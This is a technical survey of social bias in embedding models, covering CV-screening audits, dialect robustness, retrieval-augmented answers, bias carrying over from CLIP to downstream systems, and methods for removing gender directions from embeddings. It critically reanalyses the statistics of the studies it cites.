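Rewriting a sentence in another dialect can change its embedding very little. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared sentences in Standard American English with versions in five other varieties, including African American, Appalachian and Indian English. With Google's EmbeddingGemma, the matched pairs had average cosine similarities above 0.98, higher than for translations into other languages or copies with scrambled letters. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41.

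A rule-based program had generated those dialect versions. Real tweets in African American English had a lower average cosine similarity, 0.92, with human-written standard versions. That was slightly below the figure for copies with a few swapped letters (0.956) but far above the figure for unrelated texts.

This is good evidence that EmbeddingGemma recognises the shared meaning, but Yang did not rank the two versions against a fixed query. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine of $c$ with each other, their cosines with a third can differ by as much as

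$$\sqrt{2-2c}$$

For a $c$ of 0.98, the limit is 0.2. Actual differences would usually be much smaller, but in the CV example a difference of 0.004 determined who got an interview.

### The 2024 CV audit

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports the best-known substitution test of encoders in hiring. It covers E5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which were among the best open encoders for search at the time. All three are built on the language model Mistral-7B, and SFR-Embedding-Mistral is a further-trained version of E5-mistral-7b-instruct, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models.

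The documents were 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations such as chief executive, accountant, engineer and secondary school teacher. Wilson and Caliskan put a name at the start of each CV, where encoders tend to give extra weight. They used 20 first names for each of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally common among Black and white Americans. They chose white names that were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to reflect the sizes of the two populations.

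They first checked that cosine similarity was a sensible way to match CVs with jobs. CVs without names had cosine similarities 0.0437 higher on average with job descriptions from their own occupation than with those from other occupations.

For each job description, they then selected the 10% of CVs with the highest cosines. The 20 teachers' CVs, each with 80 different names, gave 1,600 documents, of which 160 were selected. If names made no difference, about 80 of these would have white names and 80 would have Black names. A chi-square test compares the actual counts $O_i$ with the expected counts $E_i$:

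$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

If 95 of the selected CVs had white names and 65 had Black names, the result would be 15²/80 + 15²/80, or about 5.6, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 0.05 level. Three encoders and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. The table shows the percentage of tests with a significant bias towards each side.

| Names compared | First group favoured | Second group favoured | No significant difference |
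|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Men's / women's | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White men's / white women's | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
| White women's / Black women's | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| Black women's / Black men's | 66.7 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| White men's / Black men's | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages in the first row don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27. They roughly fit 69, 7 and 5 out of 81, perhaps because they combine results from three different cut-offs.

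Black men's names did worst, losing to white men's names in every test. Separate tests of race and gender would miss much of this pattern, because women's names did worse than men's overall but better among Black names.

The gender results, however, are hard to reconcile. Men's names were favoured in 14 of the 27 overall tests, but in only five of the tests among white names and four among Black names. So in at least five cases, men's names did significantly better overall but not among either white or Black names. Combining the groups changes which CVs reach the top 10%, which might explain some of these cases, but Wilson and Caliskan don't discuss the discrepancy.

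The preferences didn't match the make-up of the workforce either. Some tests for engineering jobs favoured women's names, although only 15.4% of engineers in the corresponding US job category are women. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the encoders treat white and male as a general default instead of linking each group with particular jobs.

### Name frequency, CV length and the size of the effect

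Encoders may favour common names regardless of race. When Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that were about as frequent as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favoured in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The figure of 85.1% is therefore poor evidence that the encoders associate Black names with being less suitable for a job. The original result could still matter in practice, because an encoder that favours common names benefits white applicants if they have such names more often.

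The frequencies are also rough because they include every use of a word, so "May", "Hope" and "Grant" look far more common than they are as names. "John Williams" appears 643,330 times in the text collection, no doubt partly because of the film composer. The white names in the second set include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which may suggest an older applicant.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), another audit of CV screening, warns against treating a name's effect as the effect of race alone. Models may also fail to recognize the race a name is meant to signal. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tested whether four language models could guess applicants' race from their names. The models identified Arab names in 93.5% of answers but Black names in only 45.8%.

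CV length affects measured bias because a name makes up a larger share of a short text. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each CV down to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%. All of the increase came from tests that favoured women's names. For race, the short CVs produced more results in favour of Black names (33.3%) and fewer in favour of white names (62.9%). Shortening the CVs made group differences easier to detect but less one-sided.

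None of these percentages measures the size of the advantage. Each test apparently pools all the job descriptions for an occupation, and the 52 for teachers would give at least 8,320 selected CVs, enough to make a split of 51.1% to 48.9% statistically significant. The selections are also not independent, as with SEAT's repeated names, so the test overstates the certainty of the results.

The audit also can't show how often hiring software rejects Black men. Its pool contained 80 copies of every CV, differing only in name. A real employer normally receives each CV once, and differences in experience would often outweigh the name. Commercial products may hide names, filter by qualifications or leave the choice to a recruiter. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan knew of no independent audit of such products for race or gender bias.

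### Commercial encoders and fragile rankings

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on four commercial encoders: two from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral. They used 154 job adverts, 525 CVs written by a language model and 1,175 from a public collection.

The favoured group depended on the encoder. When Cohere's model ranked the generated CVs, white women were the largest group in the top 10% for 48% of job adverts. When Mistral's model ranked them, white men were the largest group for 73% of adverts and white women for only 5%. It is therefore risky to apply the results for the three open encoders to other products.

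Seshadri and colleagues found a significant imbalance between groups in 3.66% of tests when they tested each job advert separately, and in 30.68% when they pooled the adverts for each occupation. They attribute the increase mainly to the larger samples, not to a change in the rankings.

They also measured exclusion, the share of the top $n$ CVs that fall out of the top $n$ after a change. Replacing the name with one that suggested a different race or gender removed an average of 46% of the top five CVs. Replacing it with another name from the same group had about the same effect, so the 46% doesn't by itself show strong discrimination. Formatting changes could have an even larger effect. In Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five.

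Much of the exclusion therefore comes from rankings so close that almost any change can reorder them. A difference between the two directions of a name change is better evidence of bias. In Mistral's model, giving a man's CV a woman's name removed 63% of the top five, while the reverse change removed 28%. If the model were merely sensitive to names, both changes should have had about the same effect. In the other three encoders, giving a woman's CV a man's name had the larger effect.

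These figures come from the generated CVs, which are mostly for technology and office jobs and resemble one another. Name changes had a smaller effect on the public CVs, removing about 25% on average across several values of $n$, compared with about 32% for the generated ones.

### Gender in CVs without names

Deleting names would prevent these direct effects, but other words can still reveal gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine embedding models on FairCVdb, a collection of 24,000 invented applicants with short biographies. A classifier predicted gender correctly for 96.9% to 99.5% of applicants from the original biographies. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%, highest for text-embedding-3-large. The classifier also received separate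 fields for details such as education and experience, so some of the remaining accuracy may not come from the embeddings.

They then trained models to predict hiring scores with a built-in gender bias, and checked how many of the 100 applicants with the best unbiased scores were also in the predicted top 100. With the original biographies and text-embedding-3-large, the predicted top 100 included 95.9% of the men from that group and 47.0% of the women. Removing names and other explicit signs of gender changed these figures to 85.7% and 70.6%, which was much fairer but still left a gap of 15 percentage points.

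Language models can add gendered wording to the CVs they write. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German CVs from 30 anonymous profiles, each paired with 40 different names. The researchers then deleted the names and replaced masculine and feminine job words with common forms. A simple word-count classifier could still identify which CVs had originally had a woman's name, with 87.7% accuracy for Gemini, 82.5% for ChatGPT and 67.0% for one version of Qwen.

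The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the language models used more often for women. For men, ChatGPT more often used the gendered forms "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau", which the researchers had merged into one term. The classifier could hardly distinguish CVs written for German names from those written for Turkish names. An encoder could pick up the same differences in wording, but Leininger and colleagues did not test one. They also point out that being able to recover gender from a CV does not prove discrimination.

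The evidence from documents that people wrote is weaker. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026), researchers replaced all names and pronouns in letters for a medical training programme with female ones. Models still predicted the applicants' gender with 63% accuracy, and hiding the most revealing words lowered this to 60%. If one gender was more common among the applicants, a model could do better than 50% by always guessing it, so the letters may reveal less about gender than the 63% suggests.

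### How retrieval shapes a chatbot's answers

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an encoder finds documents similar to the user's question and a language model uses them to write an answer. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) studied how the encoder affects the answer. It used 145 questions that could be answered correctly with either a man or a woman, such as one asking for a famous athlete who broke several records.

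The score is the share of results naming women minus the share naming men, so −1 means only men and 1 means only women. The documents chosen by the encoder GTE-base scored −0.25. Six language models scored between −0.51 and −0.67 without documents, and between −0.51 and −0.66 with them.

Kim and colleagues then trained versions of the encoder with different biases and connected 20 of them to each language model. The bias of the answers, $R$, rose in a nearly straight line with the bias of the encoder, $E$:

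$$R=sE+L+\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the language model's own bias, $s$ is how strongly the model responds to the retrieved document, and $\varepsilon$ covers other effects, such as irrelevant documents.

For the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, $R$ was −0.64 with the original encoder and would reach 0 with an encoder bias of 0.32. A line through those two points has a slope of about 1.1, so an encoder with no bias would give an $R$ of about −0.36, which means about 32% of the people named would be women if every answer named one person. Balanced answers therefore required an encoder biased towards women, to offset the language model's bias towards men. The encoders that achieved this were almost as good at ordinary searches as the original.

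Political questions gave less consistent results. The language models responded less to the encoder's bias, and the encoder bias needed for balanced answers ranged from −0.22 to 0.53 (positive values are conservative). A developer who changes the language model may therefore have to adjust the encoder again.

These scores measure who or what the answers favour, not whether they contain stereotypes. A score of 0 is only one possible reference point, and a developer might instead prefer answers that reflect the documents in the collection. The experiments gave each language model just one document per question, so a chatbot that reads several might depend less on which one the encoder ranks first.

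## Whether bias in an encoder predicts bias in its uses

In the chatbot experiments by Kim and colleagues, the bias of the answers rose in a nearly straight line with the bias of the encoder. If this were true in general, developers could test an encoder once instead of testing every product built on it. Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether it holds for CLIP, but they compared different things, and both results can be true. Ghate and colleagues, in the study that scored single faces with SC-EAT, report that bias in the embeddings carries over to search results, with an average correlation of 0.83. Ramos and colleagues found no significant link, in 28 comparisons, between the bias before and after they connected CLIP to a language model.

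### Comparing a face's score with its search results

One case in the study by Ghate and colleagues uses 1,000 images of Black women. The researchers gave each image an SC-EAT score based on 25 positive and 25 negative words. They then used the image as a search query and took the 500 closest sentences from a set of about 20,000, each built around one word. People had already rated the valence of every word, so the researchers averaged the ratings of the 500 words to measure how positive the results were. They then calculated the rank correlation between the SC-EAT scores and the average ratings across the 1,000 images.

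They repeated this for six groups, using BLIP-2 and two sizes of CLIP. They also reversed the search, using phrases such as "Black woman" to retrieve pictures with valence ratings. In other experiments, they scored pleasant and unpleasant items by their closeness to each group, then counted how often that group appeared in the results. The table gives the average correlations.

| What the researchers compared | Pictures retrieving text | Text retrieving pictures |
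|---|---|---|
| Valence, for items such as roses (baseline) | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Group, for faces or group names (baseline) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Valence, for faces or group names | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Group, for pleasant and unpleasant items | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The average of 0.83 covers 114 correlations, including 42 baselines, which only test whether the models retrieve fitting results. Without the baselines, the average is still about 0.82.

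Each correlation for faces covers only one group, so it shows whether the images of Black women with the lowest scores also retrieve the most negative words, but not whether images of Black women retrieve more negative words than images of white men. The evidence for a difference between groups comes from the SC-EAT scores, which averaged −1.43 for Black women, −1.31 for Black men, 0.44 for white men, 0.45 for white women and 1.21 for Asian women on a standardised scale.

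### How much of the agreement is built in

Both numbers for a face come from its cosines with the same set of sentences. To see why they tend to agree, split the cosine between face $f$ and sentence $j$ into three parts:

$$\cos(f,j)=u_f+b_f\,v_j+e_{fj}$$

Here $u_f$ is how close the face is to text in general, $v_j$ is the valence of the word, $b_f$ is how much closer the face is to positive words than to negative ones, and $e_{fj}$ is everything else. SC-EAT compares the cosines for high and low values of $v_j$, so it mostly measures $b_f$. In the search, a larger $b_f$ moves positive words up the ranking. Both numbers therefore measure $b_f$, and we expect them to be correlated.

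The correlation could still have been low, because the top 500 sentences are only 2.5% of the total and a face might mainly retrieve words like "forehead" or "portrait", whatever their valence. The result shows that valence has enough influence in these models to affect the top of the ranking. It is much weaker evidence that bias spreads from an encoder to a separate system, since the search uses only the encoder.

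Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the relationship isn't trivial, because it differs between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved pictures for group names, the correlation was 0.86 for white women but 0.51 for Asian men and 0.53 for Black men. These differences show that the arithmetic alone doesn't determine the result. But a rank correlation also falls when the items barely differ, because small random variations then set their order. If all the phrases for Asian men had similar scores, their correlation would be low even if the search results fully reflected the bias.

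The proposed explanation for the group differences is also doubtful. Ghate and colleagues link low correlations to phrases rare in English text, and they found "white women" to be rarer than "Black women". This fits the baseline test, which used group names to retrieve faces and where BLIP-2 had a correlation of 0.53 for white women and 0.86 for Black women, but not the valence experiment, where white women had the highest correlation.

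The baseline with roses and similar items is not a demanding comparison either, because it used only the 25 most positive and 25 most negative items. A model that separated these two sets perfectly but ordered the items within each set at random would already reach a correlation of 0.75.

Ghate and colleagues also conclude that bias carries over more strongly in larger models. For white women's faces, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger one. Two models are too few for a general claim, and the survey of 131 CLIP models, which they cite in support, found no significant effect of the number of parameters. Sarridis and colleagues studied a related problem, reliance on misleading cues. Across 194 models, they found a rank correlation of only 0.05 between size and accuracy on the worst-performing group in UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object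 can mislead the model. A higher correlation also doesn't mean more bias, since a model can pass on a very small bias consistently.

### Ten CLIP models connected to one language model

Many systems use CLIP only to process pictures and have a language model write the caption or answer the question. Ramos and colleagues built ten such systems from CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, connecting each model to Phi-3, a language model from Microsoft. They trained only the connector, a small network that turns CLIP's image embeddings into input for Phi-3, leaving CLIP and Phi-3 unchanged. They trained it first on 558,000 captioned pictures, then on questions and instructions about pictures, using the same data and settings for all ten systems.

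The researchers measured CLIP's bias with MaxSkew and with the divergence in recall between groups. For the finished systems, they measured whether captions and answers were better for some groups than for others. They also measured whether the captions and answers were more closely tied to gender or skin tone than those written by people. Combinations of these measures gave 28 rank correlations across the ten systems.

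None of the correlations was significant, and most were weak. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06), between CLIP's bias by ethnicity and the finished system's bias by skin tone, though ethnicity and skin tone are different attributes. The direction of the gaps did not reliably carry over either. A system built on a CLIP model that worked better for lighter-skinned people did not necessarily answer questions about them more accurately.

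With only ten systems, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would find no significant correlation about 70% of the time. The observed 0.61 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. The 28 results together make a very strong link on every task unlikely, because a true correlation of 0.8 would give a significant result about 80% of the time. But they all use the same ten systems, so they are weaker evidence than 28 separate experiments would be.

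The bias scores for CLIP were also unstable. As described earlier, the ranking of models by gender bias changed from one kind of picture to another, and Ramos and colleagues found the same for skin tone. The rank correlation with overall skin-tone bias was −0.08 for sports pictures, 0.15 for music and 0.23 for people walking. Only watermarked pictures had a clear correlation (0.56). Noise like this pulls correlations towards zero. If half the variation in both the CLIP scores and the system scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.4.

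The two studies also differ in that Ghate and colleagues compute correlations across faces or phrases within one model, while Ramos and colleagues compute them across models. Suppose ten CLIP models all place "nurse" closer to women and "mechanic" closer to men, by nearly the same amounts, and the ten captioning systems that use them repeat the pattern. Within each system, the encoder's bias would correlate almost perfectly with the captions' bias across occupations. But the correlation across the ten systems could be zero, because the small differences between them would be mostly chance.

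### Whether the systems converge

Ramos and colleagues explain their result by the convergence of the connectors' outputs. Because Phi-3 is frozen, every connector has to produce input that Phi-3 can use. With enough training, the outputs of the ten connectors should become similar, whichever CLIP model they started from, and similar outputs should lead to similar biases.

To test this, they calculated the cosine between every two PHASE pictures in each model, which gave one list of cosines per model. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists for each pair of models. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 for the original CLIP embeddings to 0.994 for the connectors' outputs, and the standard deviation fell from 0.017 to 0.003.

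This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine even if they disagree. The lists (0.5, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.5) rank two pairs of pictures in opposite orders, yet their cosine is 0.98. For two long, unrelated lists with the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the cosine is about

$$\frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.125, this gives a cosine of 0.94. If the connectors did nothing but reduce the standard deviation to 0.04, the cosine would rise to 0.994 with the lists still unrelated. Real CLIP models surely agree more than unrelated lists would, but the published figures aren't enough to distinguish convergence from a narrower cone. A correlation between the lists would be a better test, because it subtracts each list's mean first.

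Convergence is still plausible, and someone could check it directly by training several connectors for the same CLIP model, each from a different random start. If the resulting systems differed in bias as much as the ten systems did, the choice of CLIP model would matter little. The systems could still be unfair, because they would all share any bias that comes from Phi-3 and the training data. A connector also can't restore information that CLIP has lost. If CLIP gives two household items from poorer countries almost the same embedding, the finished system will probably confuse them.

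### Earlier studies of fine-tuning

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found a similar gap between bias before and after training in text models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa (trained it further on examples of a task) to identify people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

Steed and colleagues found that most of the gender bias in a model fine-tuned on biographies came from the biographies rather than from pretraining. Across 28 occupations, the pretrained model's preference for "she" or "he" had a correlation of 0.43 with the fine-tuned model's gender gap in accuracy. For toxic comments, the correlation was 0.59 across 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". But when they replaced RoBERTa's pretrained parameters with random ones before fine-tuning, the gender gaps for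 the occupations stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93 between the two versions. The 0.43 correlation arose largely because the pretraining text and the biographies came from the same society and had similar stereotypes.

In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies for an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in the model's accuracy for women relative to men. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as a debiasing method did for "nurse" was associated with a change of only 0.5% in this relative accuracy.

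Pretraining had more influence on the toxicity task. When Steed and colleagues removed every comment that mentioned an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model's pattern of bias still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. The model classified the word "gay" by itself as toxic. A model without pretraining lost the pattern. Fine-tuning can apparently replace an association when the new data contain examples of it, but deleting those examples leaves the old association in place.

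In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) studied LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, which process images and text together. They pretrained each model further on gender-neutral captions, in which "a woman walking her dog" became "a person walking their dog". They then fine-tuned the original and gender-neutral versions on the same tasks and compared them.

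The gender-neutral versions did not consistently give fewer stereotyped answers. On one set of questions about pictures, the extra training reduced the amplification of gender bias in a version of ALBEF but increased it in BLIP. But it often made accuracy more equal between pictures of men, women and people of unspecified gender. In one version of LXMERT, the largest accuracy gap between these groups fell by 4.5 points on one set of questions and rose by 0.4 on another. Most results come from a single training run, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

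For gender-neutral search queries, all the models returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, regardless of how biased they were before fine-tuning. Cabello and colleagues treat this as a sign that earlier bias made little difference. But the collection had 345 pictures of men and 207 of women, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, so most of the imbalance could come from the collection itself.

### When bias carries over

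Bias carries over most directly when an application uses the embeddings unchanged, as in a photo search or a CV ranking based on cosine similarity. Sarridis and colleagues point out that zero-shot use has no later training stage to correct the bias. Even then, a gap in cosine similarity changes the results only if the items are close enough in the ranking.

Prompting a language model also leaves its parameters unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested four models on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to one of two occupations. They measured how much more often a model chose each occupation when the pronoun was "he" rather than "she", first from the model's word probabilities and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measures was at least 0.94 in every model. For other kinds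 of bias, it could be as low as 0.42 (nationality) or 0.47 (sexual orientation).

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that earlier studies often missed links between a model's bias before and after adaptation because they used different measures at each stage. However, using the same measure on the same sentences, as Ghate and colleagues did, builds in some agreement. Bias can also fall substantially while the correlation stays high. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with prompting, but the pattern across occupations stayed almost the same.

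Whether an encoder's bias persists after fine-tuning depends on the new data and the task. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, pretrained one image model to recognise gender and others to recognise features such as hats. They then fine-tuned all of them on 1,024 celebrity photographs to detect 11 other attributes. The gender model produced more biased results for four of the attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes. Its bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data, or was harder to see than gender.

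With more fine-tuning data, the gender model and the comparison model became about equally biased, after roughly 512 photographs for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing models, because Wang and Russakovsky controlled what each model learned first. But they fine-tuned every layer, and they suggest that another study found more persistent bias because it froze some layers. Ramos and colleagues froze all of CLIP and still found no clear link, perhaps because their connectors had far more training data.

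Other relevant information can also limit the effect of an association. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, eight language models rated the likely social status of people with certain Chilean surnames, then scored applicants whose profiles were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated surnames linked to the elite 62 points out of 100 higher for status than common ones, but its scores for the applicants hardly differed. In five of the eight models, tests showed that any effect on the scores was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, which is better evidence of a negligible effect than a non-significant result would be. The correlation across models was 0.20, but eight models are too few to conclude much from it. These results may not apply to encoders, because a language model can ignore a surname, whereas an encoder combines it with the rest of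 the document in a single embedding.

Association tests may also overstate how much bias appears in ordinary text. Their sentences nearly always contain a word that identifies the group, but few real sentences do. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier detected the difference with a perfect AUC of 1.0 in test sentences, but only 0.55 to 0.75 under realistic conditions.

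A low score for an encoder doesn't guarantee a fair system either, partly because the bias may be in a component the test didn't cover. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) attributes most of CLIP's gender bias to the image encoder, but attributes most of the gender bias in PaliGemma 2, a Google model that writes about pictures, to the text side.

Training a connection between two encoders can also produce a bias that tests of each encoder alone would miss. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (Azizi, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested SteerViT, which highlights the part of a picture that matches a text prompt. SteerViT's developers froze an image encoder and a text encoder and trained only the small networks that connect them. Given pictures of four women who differed only in perceived race, SteerViT highlighted the Black woman for "the man" 75.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.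 It highlighted Black people 9.2 percentage points more often for prompts about crime than for prompts about occupations. In real photographs, the difference was 2.6 points.

The text encoder alone placed crime words no closer to "Black" than it did occupation words (d = −0.04), and without a prompt the image encoder did not favour the Black woman. Azizi and colleagues conclude that the connecting networks created the bias. Those networks may instead have linked information that was already there, because the image encoder does represent race and gender, and a null result on an association test is weak evidence that an association is absent.

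## Removing bias from embeddings and measuring again

Correlations between a model's bias scores and the bias in its results can't prove that one causes the other. Editing the embeddings tests this more directly. If deleting the gender information that a bias test detects changes the search results, that information affected them. If the results stay the same, the bias test may have measured something harmless, or the deletion may have missed some of the gender information. This approach leaves the input and the encoder unchanged, unlike removing names from a CV or switching off attention heads.

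### Subtracting a gender direction

The usual method, projection, starts from pairs of inputs that differ only in gender, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Averaging the differences between their embeddings and scaling the result to length 1 gives a gender direction $g$. Projection subtracts the part of an embedding $v$ that lies along $g$, then rescales what is left:

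$$v'=\frac{v-(v\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert v-(v\cdot g)\,g\rVert}$$

In the two-number example from the first section, $g$ is (0, 1). The text "a doctor" at (4, 1) had a cosine of 0.92 with the man's photo at (4, 3) and 0.63 with the woman's at (4, −3). Subtracting the gender part moves the text to (4, 0), and both cosines become 0.8.

Rescaling can strengthen other biases. Suppose a third number runs from young to old, and a text is at (2, 2, 1), which has length 3. Its cosine with the "old" direction (0, 0, 1) is 0.33. Removing gender leaves (2, 0, 1), which is shorter, so the cosine rises to 0.45 although the age number hasn't changed. Gerych, Parent and colleagues prove in *Wring Out the Bias* (2026) that projection always has this effect on biases at right angles to the part it removes. They propose a rotation instead, which replaces the removed part with one of the same length that is equally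 close to every group. In this example, the rotation keeps the length at 3 and the cosine at 0.33.

The size of the effect depends on how much the method removes. If the gender part has length 0.2 in an embedding of length 1, other biases grow by only 2%. But *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) removes the whole embeddings of prompts such as "a photo of a male", not just the difference between the male and female prompts. One of its hair-colour prompts had a cosine of 0.83 with the male prompt and 0.78 with the female one. Removing both gender prompts from the hair-colour embedding shortens it by at least 44% and multiplies other biases by at least 1.8. It also deletes content unrelated to gender, which is why *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes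 only the differences between prompts.

Chuang and colleagues found that plain projection can fail. On CelebA, the test of recognising blonde hair in men and women, it lowered a large CLIP model's accuracy for the worst group from 72.8% to 71.1%. For a smaller model, they report a fall from 75.9% to 61.4%, but the same three figures for projection also appear in their table for a different model on a test about birds, so one set is probably a copying error. Their remedy adjusts the projection $P_0$ so that pairs of prompts $z_i$ and $z_j$ that differ only in gender end up close together:

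$$\min_P\ \lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of pairs and $\lambda$ sets how much they count. This raised the large model's worst-group accuracy to 76.1%.

### Why one direction is not enough

Zhao and colleagues trained a linear classifier on edited embeddings of FairFace photographs to test how much gender information remained. It predicted perceived gender with 94.7% accuracy before editing and 92.9% after they removed one direction. They therefore kept training new classifiers on what was left, each time removing the direction the classifier used. Accuracy fell to 67.7% after five directions and 59.3% after ten, where guessing would give about 50%. The method then adds the same neutral value back along the removed directions for every picture, which keeps the embeddings in their usual region without separating men from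 women.

An older method, SFID, instead finds the 100 of an embedding's 512 numbers that best predict gender and replaces them with neutral averages. The classifier still reached 94.0%, because the other 412 numbers contain much the same information. The best 100 also depend on the pictures, and FairFace and FACET had only 40 in common. Zhao and colleagues say the numbers selected for different attributes overlap severely. Gender shared 37 with race and 31 with age, but race and age shared only 20, which is about what chance would produce.

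Removing whole directions doesn't separate the attributes cleanly either. Removing ten directions for age lowered the accuracy for gender to 55.5%, which is lower than when ten directions for gender were removed. The search tests below use embeddings with five directions removed.

| Model | Top-five recall: original / SFID / subspace (%) | Skew in top 100: original / SFID / subspace |
|---|---|---|
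| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 81.7 / 80.9 / 81.4 | 0.19 / 0.14 / 0.12 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 83.1 / 82.7 / 83.5 | 0.17 / 0.07 / 0.07 |
| XVLM | 96.7 / 95.7 / 96.1 | 0.24 / 0.20 / 0.19 |

In the second model, both methods reduced the skew to about that of a random list (0.08), even though SFID left gender almost as easy to recover as before. A text search apparently uses only a small part of the gender information in a picture, so a classifier's success at recovering gender is a poor predictor of the skew users see.

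### Editing captions and pictures together

An earlier approach changes only the search query. Berg and colleagues put two prompts before each query. These prompts are embeddings learned in training and don't correspond to real words. A second network predicts a person's gender from the picture's similarity to queries such as "a photo of a good person", and training adjusts the prompts to make those predictions less accurate. MaxSkew on FairFace fell from 0.233 to 0.113, while top-five recall on Flickr30K rose from 85.9% to 88.5%.

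The rise in recall came from extra training on matching Flickr30K pictures with captions. That training alone gave 90.6% recall, so reducing the bias lowered recall by about two points. When the bias was reduced without the extra training, skew fell to 0.073 but recall dropped to 64.2%. When Zhao and colleagues tried the published prompts on Flickr30K scenes, skew fell slightly in one CLIP model and rose in another, though Berg and colleagues had trained the prompts for a different version of CLIP.

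Removing the gender component from only the text embeddings leaves it in the image embeddings, where it can still affect the cosine. Suppose the second coordinate is the gender component. After projection, a query is at (4, 0), while a man's photo is at (4, 2) and a woman's is at (4, −3). The photos' gender components make their vectors longer, which lowers their cosines with the query to 0.89 and 0.80. The man's photo ranks first only because its gender component is smaller. Projecting the photos too moves both to (4, 0), and they tie.

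Lian and colleagues compared editing text embeddings, image embeddings and both. On Flickr30K, their method reduced MaxSkew from 0.203 to 0.133 when it edited only text, 0.134 when it edited only images and 0.118 when it edited both. Editing both lowered top-five recall from 91.0% to 90.4%, while plain projection of the text lowered it to 84.4%. But plain projection also deletes whole prompt embeddings, so editing only the text may not be the main reason for its lower recall.

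In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024; published at CVPR 2025) attribute the loss of accuracy to unequal treatment of pictures and texts. They also report that association tests found different biases in CLIP's picture and text embeddings, so the same edit may not suit both. They trained a small network to estimate the biased part of each embedding, then subtracted that part. The training aims to make the parts removed from a picture and its caption similar, and to make "a photo of a male dancer" and "a photo of a female dancer" match the same pictures after the subtraction.

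The table compares this joint method with Chuang and colleagues' adjusted text projection and with CLIP-clip, which removes the same dimensions from image and text embeddings. All results are for gender bias in one CLIP model.

| Measure | Original | Text projection | CLIP-clip | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew, FairFace | 0.218 | 0.161 | 0.103 | 0.080 |
| MaxSkew, UTKFace | 0.114 | 0.179 | 0.083 | 0.040 |
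| MaxSkew, FACET | 0.478 | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.446 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 68.3 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 68.1 |
| Correct caption in top five (%) | 96.4 | 94.3 | 95.4 | 96.6 |
| Correct picture in top five (%) | 85.5 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 84.3 |

The joint method reduced bias most and kept nearly all of the accuracy on ImageNet. Text projection lost accuracy on two of the three matching tasks but slightly improved the third. On FACET, which shows people's whole bodies, no method changed the bias much. The overrepresented gender had about 1.6 times its expected share both before and after the joint method, which was trained on close-up faces from FairFace.

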